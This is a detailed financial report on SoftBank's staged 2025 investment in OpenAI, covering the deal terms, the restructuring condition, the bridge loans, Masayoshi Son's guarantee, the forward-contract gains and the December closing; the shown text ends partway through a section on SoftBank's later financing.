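# The $10 billion first payment of SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI

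## The March 2025 agreement and its terms

On 31 March 2025 SoftBank Group Corp., a Tokyo-listed investment company, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in two payments. OpenAI received the first payment, $10 billion from SoftBank and a group of co-investors, on 15 April. The second was due in December, and its size depended on whether OpenAI had by then changed how its for-profit company divided profits.

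### Background

When SoftBank signed the agreement, it had already invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI since September 2024 through Vision Fund 2, a fund it controls, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). Most of that sum appears in press reports. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank put $500 million into OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024 and later agreed to buy $1.6 billion of shares from current and former employees.

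The two companies were also partners in Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. In a joint statement on 21 January, SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), they said the venture intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was chairman. SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were all to contribute equity, so OpenAI needed capital for its own contribution.

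OpenAI's legal structure made it awkward to invest in. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI described the subsidiary at the time as a "capped-profit" company, meaning that investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and the nonprofit would get anything above it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the limit at 100 times the original stake, so someone who invested $1 million would receive at most $100 million.

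By 2025, several layers of companies separated OpenAI's nonprofit from its business, as TechRepublic explained in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. The nonprofit, employees and investors held their interests through a holding company, which owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC (OpenAI Global), the company that would receive SoftBank's money. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global.

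A company like this shares profit through an economic waterfall, which pays one group of owners what they are owed before paying the next. OpenAI wanted a simpler arrangement. In December 2024, *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed turning the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others it affects. The new corporation would have ordinary shares, which OpenAI said would let it raise capital on "conventional terms". This proposal was still pending when SoftBank signed.

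### Price, securities and syndication

SoftBank's board approved the investment on 27 March 2025 and left the final terms to Son and Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer. SoftBank published the main terms on 1 April. Neither SoftBank nor OpenAI appears to have published the contract. A stock-market listing might eventually make it public, but OpenAI's first filing for one, in 2026, was confidential, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The public record therefore consists of SoftBank's summary of the terms, its later filings and what its executives told analysts.

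The parties valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new investment (the pre-money valuation). Adding the $40 billion gives a post-money valuation of $300 billion, the figure that OpenAI led with in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) and most headlines used. At that price the full $40 billion would buy about 13.3% of the company (40 divided by 300), and SoftBank's expected $30 billion would buy 10%. The Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary (2025) noted in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* that $300 billion was almost double the $157 billion at which OpenAI had raised money in October. Part of that rise is the new cash. Without it, the valuation rose about 66% in roughly half a year, from $157 billion to $260 billion.

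The same valuation applied to both closings, although they were months apart. On a call with analysts on 7 August 2025, recorded in SoftBank's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025), one participant mentioned press reports that OpenAI employees might sell shares at a $500 billion valuation. Goto would not comment on the reports, but he said that SoftBank had already fixed its terms and would invest in December at the valuation of the first closing. SoftBank would therefore benefit from any rise in OpenAI's value before then.

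In April, SoftBank bought convertible interest rights rather than shares. The rights would convert into preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI had reorganised its profit-sharing. CNBC reported at the time that investors were getting convertible notes, a term that usually means debt, but SoftBank's summary gives no interest rate or repayment date. SoftBank planned to carry the rights at fair value, revaluing them every quarter and booking the change as an investment gain or loss. It did not disclose what would happen to the rights if the reorganisation did not take place.

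The preferred shares would have a 1x liquidation preference, meaning that if OpenAI were sold or wound up, their holders would get back what they had paid before common shareholders got anything. If the full $40 billion had been invested and OpenAI then sold for $150 billion, the preference would bring $40 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 13.3% stake in common stock. (This ignores other investors with similar rights and assumes the usual form, in which holders take either the preference or their share of the price.) Above a sale price of $300 billion, the preference would add nothing, because the 13.3% share would be worth more than $40 billion. The preference would also disappear if OpenAI went public, since the preferred shares would then convert automatically into common stock.

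SoftBank agreed to invest the full $40 billion but planned to syndicate up to $10 billion of it to co-investors, which would reduce its own outlay to as little as $30 billion. Goto (2025), in *Message from Our CFO*, wrote that the $30 billion figure assumed that a syndicate would form. The published terms let SoftBank bring in co-investors, but they contain nothing that would have released it from paying the rest of the $40 billion if no one else invested.

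SoftBank did not name the co-investors. Ghaffary listed Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue Management, Altimeter Capital Management and Thrive Capital, and reported that the hedge fund Magnetar Capital might contribute up to $1 billion. Ghaffary also reported that SoftBank planned to pay $7.5 billion and the syndicate $2.5 billion at the first closing, then $22.5 billion and $7.5 billion at the second. A chart in *Toward the ASI Era*, a chapter of SoftBank's 2025 annual report, shows the same figures for SoftBank's share. On 15 April the co-investors took only $1.5 billion, and SoftBank transferred the other $1 billion of the syndicate's share over the following weeks.

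SoftBank said it would borrow from Mizuho Bank and other lenders for the April payment. It used a bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a payment until longer-term funding is ready. Goto told analysts in August that the loan ran for a year, so SoftBank had until the spring of 2026 to replace it with permanent funding. SoftBank also said the deal did not change its borrowing limits.

### What OpenAI wanted the money for

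OpenAI's statement of 31 March said the money would support AI research, computing infrastructure and better tools for the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. It presented the $40 billion as a single sum and did not mention that part of it was conditional. A CNBC report, carried by NBC Miami as *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said that about $18 billion, or 45% of the full amount, would go towards OpenAI's commitment to Stargate. A good part of SoftBank's money would therefore pass through OpenAI to a venture for which SoftBank itself had financial responsibility.

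### The funding condition

SoftBank made the size of the second closing depend on what it called the "Funding Conditions". It would invest up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global "completes a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, "or in certain circumstances, early 2026". If OpenAI Global missed the deadline, SoftBank would invest $10 billion. SoftBank did not say which circumstances would allow the extra time. A footnote to its annual report described the recapitalisation as one of "certain closing conditions", so there may have been others it did not list.

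Most press accounts simplified the condition. Reuters, in *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*, described the December money as contingent on OpenAI "transitioning to for-profit", and CNBC wrote of restructuring into a for-profit entity. These descriptions are imprecise, because OpenAI Global was already a for-profit company. SoftBank asked for new rules on who received the profits, in what order and up to what limit.

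Ghaffary's source said that OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. The condition, as SoftBank published it, did not require that. A reorganisation that removed the profit caps but left the nonprofit in charge could have satisfied it, at least on a literal reading, though the unpublished contract may define the term more narrowly.

OpenAI's conversion plan needed the approval of Microsoft and California's attorney general, CNBC reported, and OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk was challenging it in court. OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025, when its for-profit became a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

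### The two outcomes in numbers

The condition applied only to the second closing, so OpenAI Global would get the first $10 billion whatever happened to its structure. The table uses the planned split with co-investors, and its right-hand column assumes that they would still have invested their $7.5 billion in December.

| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| First closing: SoftBank | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
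| First closing: co-investors | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Second closing: SoftBank | up to $22.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing: co-investors | up to $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| SoftBank's total | up to $30 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Total for OpenAI | up to $40 billion | $27.5 billion |

Without a recapitalisation, SoftBank's full commitment at the second closing would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion. Its own expected payment would fall by less, from $22.5 billion to $10 billion, because the treatment of syndication would also change. Money from co-investors would reduce SoftBank's payment dollar for dollar if there was a recapitalisation, but would otherwise be added to the full $10 billion that SoftBank owed.

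Goto described the same arrangement in August, when an analyst asked whether there was a plan in case OpenAI's conversion did not happen. He said SoftBank would reduce only its own investment, from $30 billion to $10 billion, and that syndication to outside investors would continue as planned. His answer about syndication was a statement of intent, since SoftBank had published no commitment by any co-investor to stay in if the recapitalisation failed.

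Newspapers and broadcasters gave a different minimum for SoftBank, $20 billion. CNBC reported that its total could fall to "as low as $20 billion", and Ghaffary reported that SoftBank would have the option to go from $30 billion down to $20 billion. The $20 billion is SoftBank's commitment before syndication, $10 billion at each of the two closings. The $30 billion, however, is what remained after syndication, so the two figures are not comparable. SoftBank's commitment would drop from $40 billion to $20 billion if counted before syndication, or from $30 billion to $17.5 billion if counted after it.

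News reports also disagreed about how much the whole round could shrink. The Wall Street Journal put the possible cut at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*. CNBC put it at $10 billion, with SoftBank contributing $20 billion and the other investors still contributing $10 billion, in a report NBC Philadelphia carried as *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*. The likeliest explanation is that the Journal counted only what SoftBank had committed to pay, while CNBC included the other investors' money. CNBC's total of $30 billion is $2.5 billion higher than the one in the table. It fits SoftBank's terms if co-investors brought a full $10 billion to the second closing alone, which SoftBank's wording seems to allow.

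A failed recapitalisation would also have lowered OpenAI's post-money valuation below the headline figure, to $287.5 billion if it raised $27.5 billion, or $280 billion if it raised only the $20 billion SoftBank had committed. OpenAI stood to lose between $10 billion and $20 billion of funding if it missed the deadline, depending on how much the co-investors were still willing to invest.

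## The April 2025 payment and the loans behind it

OpenAI Global received $10 billion on 15 April 2025, with $8.5 billion from Vision Fund 2 and $1.5 billion from co-investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report* (May 2025). The fund borrowed its entire share from SoftBank, which borrowed the same amount from banks.

### From $8.5 billion to $7.5 billion

The co-investors contributed $1.5 billion, $1 billion less than planned, and Vision Fund 2 covered the difference. The fund kept the right to pass on up to $1 billion more of its convertible interest rights within 90 days of the closing, that is, by 14 July. By the end of May it had passed on enough to reduce its investment to $7.5 billion, according to SoftBank Group's 2025 annual report.

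The cash flows in SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) include an $8.5 billion payment by the fund and $1 billion that it later received from co-investors. The fund seems to have passed the rights on at cost, since it received $1 billion for $1 billion of its investment.

Vision Fund 2 paid $8.5 billion on 15 April and kept $7.5 billion of the investment. SoftBank's later summaries usually give only the second figure. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, for example, lists a $7.5 billion investment at the first closing.

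SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2025) gives a third figure, $8.6 billion, for the amount invested in OpenAI between April and September. This is the $7.5 billion plus a separate investment of about $1.1 billion that the fund made in August.

### The co-investors

The best evidence on who joined SoftBank is still Ghaffary's list of Microsoft, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive. Magnetar and Founders Fund had only been in talks to join. The list appeared two weeks before the closing and covered the whole round, so it does not show which of these investors paid in April and which paid in December. It also gave no amount for any of the four.

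By the end of September 2025, co-investors had committed the full $10 billion that SoftBank wanted to syndicate, SoftBank Group told investors in November. An amendment of 4 August had raised the maximum size of the round by $1 billion, to $41 billion, and reserved the increase for co-investors, according to SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Results Investor Briefing* (2026). Only $2.5 billion of the co-investors' money belonged to the first closing, and SoftBank had finished placing that by the end of May, so anyone who first joined the round in the summer or autumn was paying for the second closing.

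### Two loans for one payment

SoftBank borrowed from Mizuho Bank and other lenders through a one-year bridge loan. SoftBank's loan to Vision Fund 2 ran for four years, until April 2029, although the fund could repay it early. SoftBank therefore took on refinancing risk, since it had to repay or replace the bank loan on time even if the fund had not yet repaid anything.

The fund pledged its new OpenAI rights to SoftBank as security. When the rights became preferred shares of OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, the shares took their place as collateral. The internal loan ranked below the fund's borrowings from banks and other outside lenders, but above the preferred equity that SoftBank had put into the fund. (Preferred equity is capital that the fund must return, with a fixed payment on top, before its ordinary owners get anything.)

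SoftBank set the interest rate on the internal loan based on an independent organisation's estimate of what an outside lender would have charged for similar financing. The bank loan appears as debt in the group's accounts, but the internal loan does not, because SoftBank consolidates the fund and the two sides of the loan cancel out.

### Masayoshi Son's guarantee

Son personally guaranteed 17.25% of the principal and interest on SoftBank's internal loan to the fund. SoftBank still owed its own banks the full $8.5 billion.

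The percentage comes from a co-investment programme that SoftBank introduced in summer 2021. SoftBank said it wanted Son to share in Vision Fund 2's profits and losses so that he would have more reason to concentrate on managing its investments. Under the programme, MASA USA LLC, a company Son controls, owns 17.25% of the ordinary equity in the subsidiary that holds most of the fund's private investments, including OpenAI, and SoftBank owns the other 82.75%. Other executives may join later, but SoftBank Group had not chosen any as of February 2026.

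MASA USA did not have to pay for its equity up front. At the end of March 2025 it owed the fund's subsidiary $3.05 billion, which was the $2.92 billion purchase price plus $298 million in accrued charges, less $173 million in distributions that the fund had credited against the debt. The company is charged 3% a year on the unpaid price and can pay at any time during the subsidiary's life. As security, Son has pledged the equity, given a separate personal guarantee and deposited 8.9 million SoftBank shares (35.6 million after the January 2026 share split). The purchase price was still $2.92 billion at the end of 2025, so Son's company does not appear to have taken on any new equity commitment for the OpenAI investment, and his additional exposure was the guarantee.

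If the OpenAI stake had fallen in value, the loss would have reached the fund's backers in this order:

1. The ordinary equity, which SoftBank and MASA USA share.
2. SoftBank's preferred equity.
3. SoftBank's internal loan, with Son covering part of it.
4. The fund's outside lenders.

The ordinary equity was already worth nothing when the fund made the April payment. Vision Fund 2 had lost $22.9 billion since its inception, before taxes and other deductions, and SoftBank Group valued the interest held by Son's company, MASA USA, at zero on 31 March 2025. MASA USA still owed the price of that interest, so Son had a large paper loss, but a further fall in the fund's value would not have reduced the value of his equity. It would have reduced the value of SoftBank's preferred equity first, and then of its loan.

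MASA USA also has to cover 17.25% of any shortfall on the preferred equity when the fund makes its final distribution, but only up to the amount it has received back from the fund, which was $173 million at the end of 2025. Without the personal guarantee, SoftBank would have borne nearly all of a loss on the loan-financed stake.

If the fund had repaid none of the $8.5 billion, Son would have owed about $1.47 billion plus his share of the interest, and SoftBank would have lost the other $7.03 billion. The published terms are less clear about a partial default. On a $2 billion shortfall, Son might have owed 17.25% of the missing money ($345 million) or up to 17.25% of the whole loan ($1.47 billion). A fall in OpenAI's value alone would presumably not have triggered the guarantee, since the fund had other assets and four years to repay.

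The programme also delays Son's share of any profit. MASA USA gets no distributions until the proceeds and remaining value of the subsidiary's investments, after borrowings, exceed 130% of what they cost. The restriction then eases in steps and disappears at 200%. Any distributions go first towards what the company owes for its equity. At the end of December 2025, after large gains on OpenAI, Vision Fund 2's investments had produced or were still worth $92.7 billion against a cost of $95.2 billion, or about 97%. (This covers the whole fund, including some investments outside the programme, so it is only a rough guide to the test.)

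### The $15 billion bridge financing

The $8.5 billion was the larger part of $15 billion in bridge financing that SoftBank arranged in April 2025. The other $6.5 billion was for buying Ampere Computing, a US chip designer that SoftBank had agreed to acquire in March. SoftBank's accounts list two bridge loans, while the financial press generally describes a single loan of $15 billion.

SoftBank signed the Ampere loan agreement on 10 April, five days before it paid OpenAI. Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and JPMorgan arranged the loan, which had no collateral or guarantor. SoftBank could not draw the money until the acquisition closed, which required approval from US regulators, so it had borrowed only $8.5 billion of the $15 billion when it paid OpenAI.

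SoftBank drew the Ampere money in the last quarter of 2025. Repayment was still due on 10 April 2026, so the nominally one-year loan had at most a little over six months left to run.

Mizuho led the $15 billion financing, which attracted 20 lenders in syndication, according to *SoftBank lines up mammoth loan for OpenAI deal* (2026) in the capital markets trade publication IFR. (Syndication here means banks dividing up the loan, not investors dividing up the OpenAI stake.) Twelve of the lenders took $850 million or more each, totaling $11.45 billion, and the rest took the remaining $3.55 billion.

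It is unclear whether IFR's count of 20 banks includes Mizuho. If it does not, the total would be at least 21. SoftBank's May report named only Mizuho for the OpenAI loan and the three arrangers for the Ampere loan. Those are the leading banks for each loan, so the shorter lists do not contradict IFR's count.

Sources also differ on the purpose of the loan. 9fin, a news service covering debt markets, linked the whole $15 billion to the Ampere acquisition, which cost only $6.5 billion. SoftBank's own account, which splits the loan between OpenAI and Ampere, is more reliable, and IFR also mentioned both companies.

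SoftBank's chief financial officer said in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* that the best time to sell assets is often not when the company needs cash for an investment, so it first takes out a short-term bridge loan and then looks for longer-term funding while the loan is running. SoftBank discusses possible investments with some banks early and has largely settled the financing by the time it announces a deal. The bridge loan gives SoftBank more choice about when to sell, but SoftBank must find the money to replace it within a fixed period, whatever the market conditions.

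### Repayment

SoftBank repaid $1 billion of the OpenAI loan by the end of September 2025. Vision Fund 2 had received the same amount from co-investors after the closing, so their money may have passed through the fund and SoftBank to the banks. SoftBank repaid another $2 billion between October and December. The table shows the balances derived from SoftBank's two investor briefings.

| | OpenAI loan outstanding | Ampere loan outstanding | Total |
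|---|---|---|---|
| After the payment of 15 April 2025 | $8.5 billion | not yet drawn | $8.5 billion |
| 30 September 2025 | $7.5 billion | not yet drawn | $7.5 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $5.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $12.0 billion |

Vision Fund 2 finished repaying its internal loan by February 2026, more than three years early, which released Son from his guarantee. SoftBank did not say in its note on the repayment where the fund got the money. The fund's OpenAI holdings had cost $10.8 billion, and SoftBank Group valued them at $18.5 billion at the end of September 2025.

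SoftBank still owed part of the bank debt behind the April payment when Son's guarantee ended. In its cash flow statements, SoftBank reported group-wide debt repayments of ¥5,061.5 billion for the nine months to December 2025 and ¥5,475.9 billion for the full year to March 2026. The difference is about ¥414 billion, or roughly $2.6 billion. Even if all of it had gone towards the OpenAI loan, SoftBank would still have owed the banks about $2.9 billion at the end of March. This assumes that SoftBank recorded any further repayments of the loan on the same line as the earlier ones.

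The rest was due in April 2026. IFR reported in March that the banks were expected to renew their lending through a new bridge loan of up to $40 billion, which SoftBank was arranging mainly for its next investment in OpenAI. 9fin reported that SoftBank would use some of the new loan to repay part of the old one.

The amounts are consistent with that. SoftBank earmarked $30 billion of the new facility for OpenAI, which left $10 billion, slightly less than the $12 billion it had owed on the two older loans at the end of December. The new facility matures in March 2027. If SoftBank used it as 9fin described, it replaced some of its April 2025 borrowing with another loan of about a year and still needed permanent funding.

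## The restructuring condition and the second payment of December 2025

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline, and its nonprofit kept control of the business. SoftBank paid the full $22.5 billion on 26 December. The payment bought shares worth $34.5 billion because OpenAI's valuation had risen since March.

### How OpenAI met the condition

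In May 2025, OpenAI changed its plans so that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It still wanted to turn its for-profit business into a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Decoder described the new plan as a hybrid that replaced an earlier plan for a complete split.

SoftBank's published condition concerned the sharing of profits, not nonprofit control, so it did not cover the part of the plan that OpenAI had dropped. SoftBank also continued to prepare for the full payment. In August, Goto told analysts on SoftBank's conference call that the second closing was still due in December, subject to conditions, and that the company was working on several ways to finance it. When an analyst asked what would happen without a "conversion to a for-profit entity", Goto replied by referring to a "reorganization", a word broad enough to include the May plan.

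OpenAI still had to reach terms with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that an agreement with Microsoft allowed the restructuring to go ahead. Microsoft received a 27% stake and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). In return, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. The deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

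OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had also spent nearly a year in talks with the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and had made several changes as a result. He did not list the changes.

The recapitalisation replaced the old profit-sharing rules with ordinary corporate ownership. According to OpenAI, all stockholders now share in any increase in the company's value in proportion to their holdings. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, therefore gave up its claim to everything above the old profit caps for a fixed share of the company. Investors' convertible interest rights became preferred shares of OpenAI Group PBC, and employees' units became common shares.

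Vision Fund 2 had bought its rights through a subsidiary, which it transferred to OpenAI Group PBC in exchange for preferred shares in that company. SoftBank Group recorded a gain of ¥159.8 billion, or about $1.0 billion, because it no longer controlled the subsidiary.

In its accounts, SoftBank Group describes the October event as the completion of "the recapitalization of the economic waterfall", almost the same words as in the funding condition. The similarity suggests that OpenAI met the condition without ending nonprofit control, but this remains an inference because the contract is unpublished.

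### Ownership after the recapitalisation

The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. SoftBank is one of the other investors. Its own figure of about 11% for its stake already included the $22.5 billion it had yet to pay, as Goto confirmed in SoftBank Group's *FY25Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025). The table is based on the assumption that the 47% also included that money, and on OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

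| Owner | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| SoftBank | about 11% | $55 billion |
| Employees and other investors | about 36% | $180 billion |

The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. The Foundation controls the corporation through its power to appoint and remove directors, whatever the size of its stake.

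### Did the deadline force the restructuring?

A penalty of $10 billion to $20 billion for missing SoftBank's deadline could have affected the outcome. OpenAI had a reason to settle quickly, even on terms that were worse for the nonprofit. Microsoft could hold out for more as the end of the year approached. The attorneys general had to consider that an objection, or just a slow review, might cost a charity's subsidiary billions of dollars.

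OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure regardless of SoftBank's deadline. In December 2024, three months before SoftBank set the deadline, it had said that ordinary shares would let it raise capital on conventional terms. The talks with the attorneys general had also begun by early 2025, going by Taylor's account. So the deadline did not start the restructuring, although it could have influenced the pace and the terms.

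The sums give some support to both sides. $20 billion was a lot of money to lose for a company that had raised $6.6 billion in its previous round, but it was only 4% of the $500 billion that Stargate intended to invest over four years. If OpenAI was serious about plans on that scale, its ability to keep raising capital mattered more than any single payment, which is a good argument for restructuring but a weaker one for doing it by December.

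OpenAI could raise money under the old structure. Investors had funded the October 2024 round, and SoftBank and its co-investors paid the first $10 billion with no guarantee that the structure would change. But SoftBank made up to $20 billion of its commitment depend on the recapitalisation. The condition was therefore both the source of the pressure to restructure and evidence that the old structure was limiting OpenAI's funding.

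Pressure of this kind may not favour investors, because a company in a hurry needs its regulators' cooperation and may concede more to get it. OpenAI decided to keep nonprofit control after SoftBank had set the deadline, which suggests that the deadline did not simply push it towards what investors wanted.

SoftBank also had less and less reason to enforce the condition. It had agreed in March to buy at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, and by October OpenAI was worth $500 billion. If the recapitalisation had failed, SoftBank would have lost the chance to buy $12.5 billion of shares at the old price. (An OpenAI that had failed to restructure would presumably have been worth less than $500 billion, so the loss is hard to quantify.)

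In October the two companies amended the agreement so that SoftBank could invest the full $22.5 billion "regardless of whether certain conditions were satisfied". SoftBank Group does not name the conditions in its accounts, but they most likely include the funding condition. It gives only the month of the amendment, which may have come before or after 28 October.

SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) instead reported that SoftBank had approved the $22.5 billion a few days before the restructuring was complete, on condition that OpenAI finished it. Both accounts could be right, because the amendment allowed SoftBank to pay in full without the conditions but, as SoftBank Group describes it, did not oblige it to. If the amendment came before the restructuring was complete, SoftBank could have paid in full even if OpenAI had failed to finish.

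The deadline probably affected when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did. It is much harder to tell whether the Foundation would have received more than 26%, or Microsoft less than 27%, if OpenAI had had more time to negotiate.

Later litigation does not appear to have undone the recapitalisation, since SoftBank Group still recorded its stake as shares in OpenAI Group PBC in accounts it approved in June 2026.

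### The second closing

OpenAI received $31 billion at the second closing, $1 billion more than the original maximum. SoftBank contributed $22.5 billion through Vision Fund 2 on 26 December, US time, including some indirect investments. The remaining $8.5 billion came from co-investors.

The extra $1 billion came from the amendment of 4 August 2025, which raised the limit for co-investors but left SoftBank's share unchanged. Three days later, an analyst asked SoftBank what it would do if too many investors applied, and Goto replied that it would in principle scale back the excess. SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2025), published in November, still put the second closing at $30 billion, which did not include the increase.

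| | First closing | Second closing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Co-investors | $2.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Total for OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $31.0 billion | $41.0 billion |

When SoftBank Group announced the payment, it called the co-investors' part of the round "oversubscribed and upsized" but did not name the co-investors. Ghaffary's list from March (Microsoft, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive) is still the best guide to who they were.

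The round's price helps explain the strong demand. It still valued OpenAI at $260 billion before new money, while reports of an employee share sale at a $500 billion valuation were circulating by early August. If the co-investors paid the same price as SoftBank, the shares they bought for $8.5 billion were worth about $13 billion in December.

### What the fixed price was worth

SoftBank's right to invest later at the March price was a forward contract, an agreement to buy something at a future date on terms fixed in advance. Such a contract becomes valuable when the market price rises above the agreed price, and SoftBank had to record that value as an asset.

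SoftBank recorded no gain on the contract until the quarter from July to September 2025. It valued the contract at $8.0 billion on 30 September and at $12.0 billion when it exercised its right on 26 December. The contract then stopped being a separate asset. SoftBank added the contract's $12.0 billion value to the $22.5 billion it had paid and recorded the new shares at $34.5 billion.

A simple calculation gives a higher figure. At the post-money valuation of $300 billion, $22.5 billion buys 7.5% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $500 billion, that share is worth $37.5 billion, which is $15.0 billion more than SoftBank paid. The co-investors' extra $1 billion makes almost no difference. SoftBank's figures suggest that the $500 billion includes the money invested in December, because its stake of about 11%, which counts that money, matches its valuation of the whole holding only if OpenAI was worth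 about $500 billion in total. If the $500 billion excluded that money, scaling up from the pre-money valuation of $260 billion would give a gain of $20.8 billion.

SoftBank's chief accounting officer, Kazuko Kimiwada, told analysts in November that the September figure was so much lower because the company had started from the $500 billion level of the October transactions and deducted an amount for certain risks. She did not name the risks, but said the deduction would no longer be necessary in the following quarter. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in that quarter, so one of the risks may have been that the recapitalisation would fail.

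The remaining $3.0 billion gap in December is probably due to dilution, which reduces the percentage of a company each existing share represents when the company issues new ones. An analyst on the same call had calculated that SoftBank's investments should add up to roughly 12% of OpenAI, not 11%. Navneet Govil, the chief financial officer of the companies that manage SoftBank's Vision Funds, said the calculation had to account for acquisitions such as io, the designer Jony Ive's company.

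This would also explain the forward contract's value. Shares worth $34.5 billion are 6.9% of a $500 billion company, compared with 7.5% in the simple calculation. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is worth $3.0 billion. However, Govil was talking about SoftBank's whole stake, and SoftBank did not publish a full calculation for the contract.

### Why SoftBank used Vision Fund 2

SoftBank signed the March agreement itself, but in August it had still not decided whether to make the second payment directly or through Vision Fund 2. Goto told analysts that the fund should hold investments with a clear route to a sale or stock-market listing, while SoftBank should hold strategic investments itself. He said OpenAI fell into both categories, and that the board would need to consider the payment because of its size.

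SoftBank decided in September to use the fund, according to its 2026 accounts, although its November presentation gives the date as October. It may have picked the fund in September and committed to the full $22.5 billion in October. Goto said in November that SoftBank chose the fund because OpenAI was a minority investment in a private company, investors expected to be able to sell their shares eventually, and SoftBank had used the same fund for its earlier payments.

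The choice mattered for Son because of his company's 17.25% interest. An analyst on the November call noted that Son could benefit directly. Goto did not address Son's interest in his reply, but said the board had confirmed the decision.

To move the investment into the fund, SoftBank had to sell the forward contract to the fund. SoftBank based the price on an independent valuation at the date of the transfer agreement. It had booked a gain of $1.8 billion on the contract by then, so the fund appears to have paid about that much. By 30 September, the contract was worth $8.0 billion.

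About $10.2 billion of the eventual $12.0 billion gain arose after the fund took over the contract. If SoftBank had kept the contract, the whole gain would have belonged to its shareholders, but because the fund held it, some of the gain could eventually go to Son's company.

The evidence does not establish that the fund underpaid. SoftBank valued the contract at the end of September using the October transactions, which had not taken place when it agreed the transfer. But reports of a sale at $500 billion had been public since at least early August, and SoftBank has not published the independent valuation, so outsiders cannot check how much those reports affected it.

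The fund's gains restored the value of Son's interest, which rose from zero in March 2025 to $3.13 billion a year later. That equaled the amount his company still owed for it.

### The stake at the end of 2025

SoftBank had spent $34.6 billion on OpenAI by the end of December and valued its stake at $54.4 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2026). The $34.6 billion includes two purchases outside the $40 billion agreement, $1.05 billion in August and $1.45 billion in October. Govil confirmed to an analyst that SoftBank bought these shares from OpenAI employees, so the money did not go to the company.

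| Investment | Cost |
|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion |
| First closing, April 2025 | $7.5 billion |
| Employee shares, August 2025 | $1.05 billion |
| Employee shares, October 2025 | $1.45 billion |
| Second closing, December 2025 | $22.5 billion |
| Total, as SoftBank reported it | $34.6 billion |

The items add up to $34.7 billion because of rounding.

The stake had gained $19.8 billion, about 60% of which ($12.0 billion) came from the forward contract. SoftBank recorded $14.6 billion of the total in its accounts for July to September, before OpenAI had finished restructuring, and another $4.2 billion in the last quarter of the year. These were paper gains, since SoftBank still held the shares.

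OpenAI now made up about 70% of Vision Fund 2's $78.1 billion of investments. An analyst had warned in August that putting the second payment into the fund would make it less diversified. The fund's other investments had lost more than $20 billion since the fund began, so its overall result depended heavily on one private company's valuation. Given SoftBank's ownership share, each $100 billion change in that valuation would change the value of its stake by about $11 billion. The stake would be worth what it had cost if OpenAI's valuation fell to about $318 billion.

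## How SoftBank financed the later payments, including $30 billion in 2026

SoftBank paid for the second closing mainly by selling listed shares and borrowing against its stake in the chip designer Arm, without a new bridge loan. In February 2026 it committed another $30 billion to OpenAI. It borrowed from banks for the first two payments of that sum and sold high-yield bonds for the third.

### Raising $22.5 billion

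SoftBank began selling shares months before the December payment. SoftBank Group told investors in February 2026 that it had sold 56.9 million shares in the US mobile operator T-Mobile for $12.7 billion between April and December 2025, two-thirds of the T-Mobile shares it had held in March 2025. It raised another $2.7 billion from its shares in Deutsche Telekom, T-Mobile's parent company.

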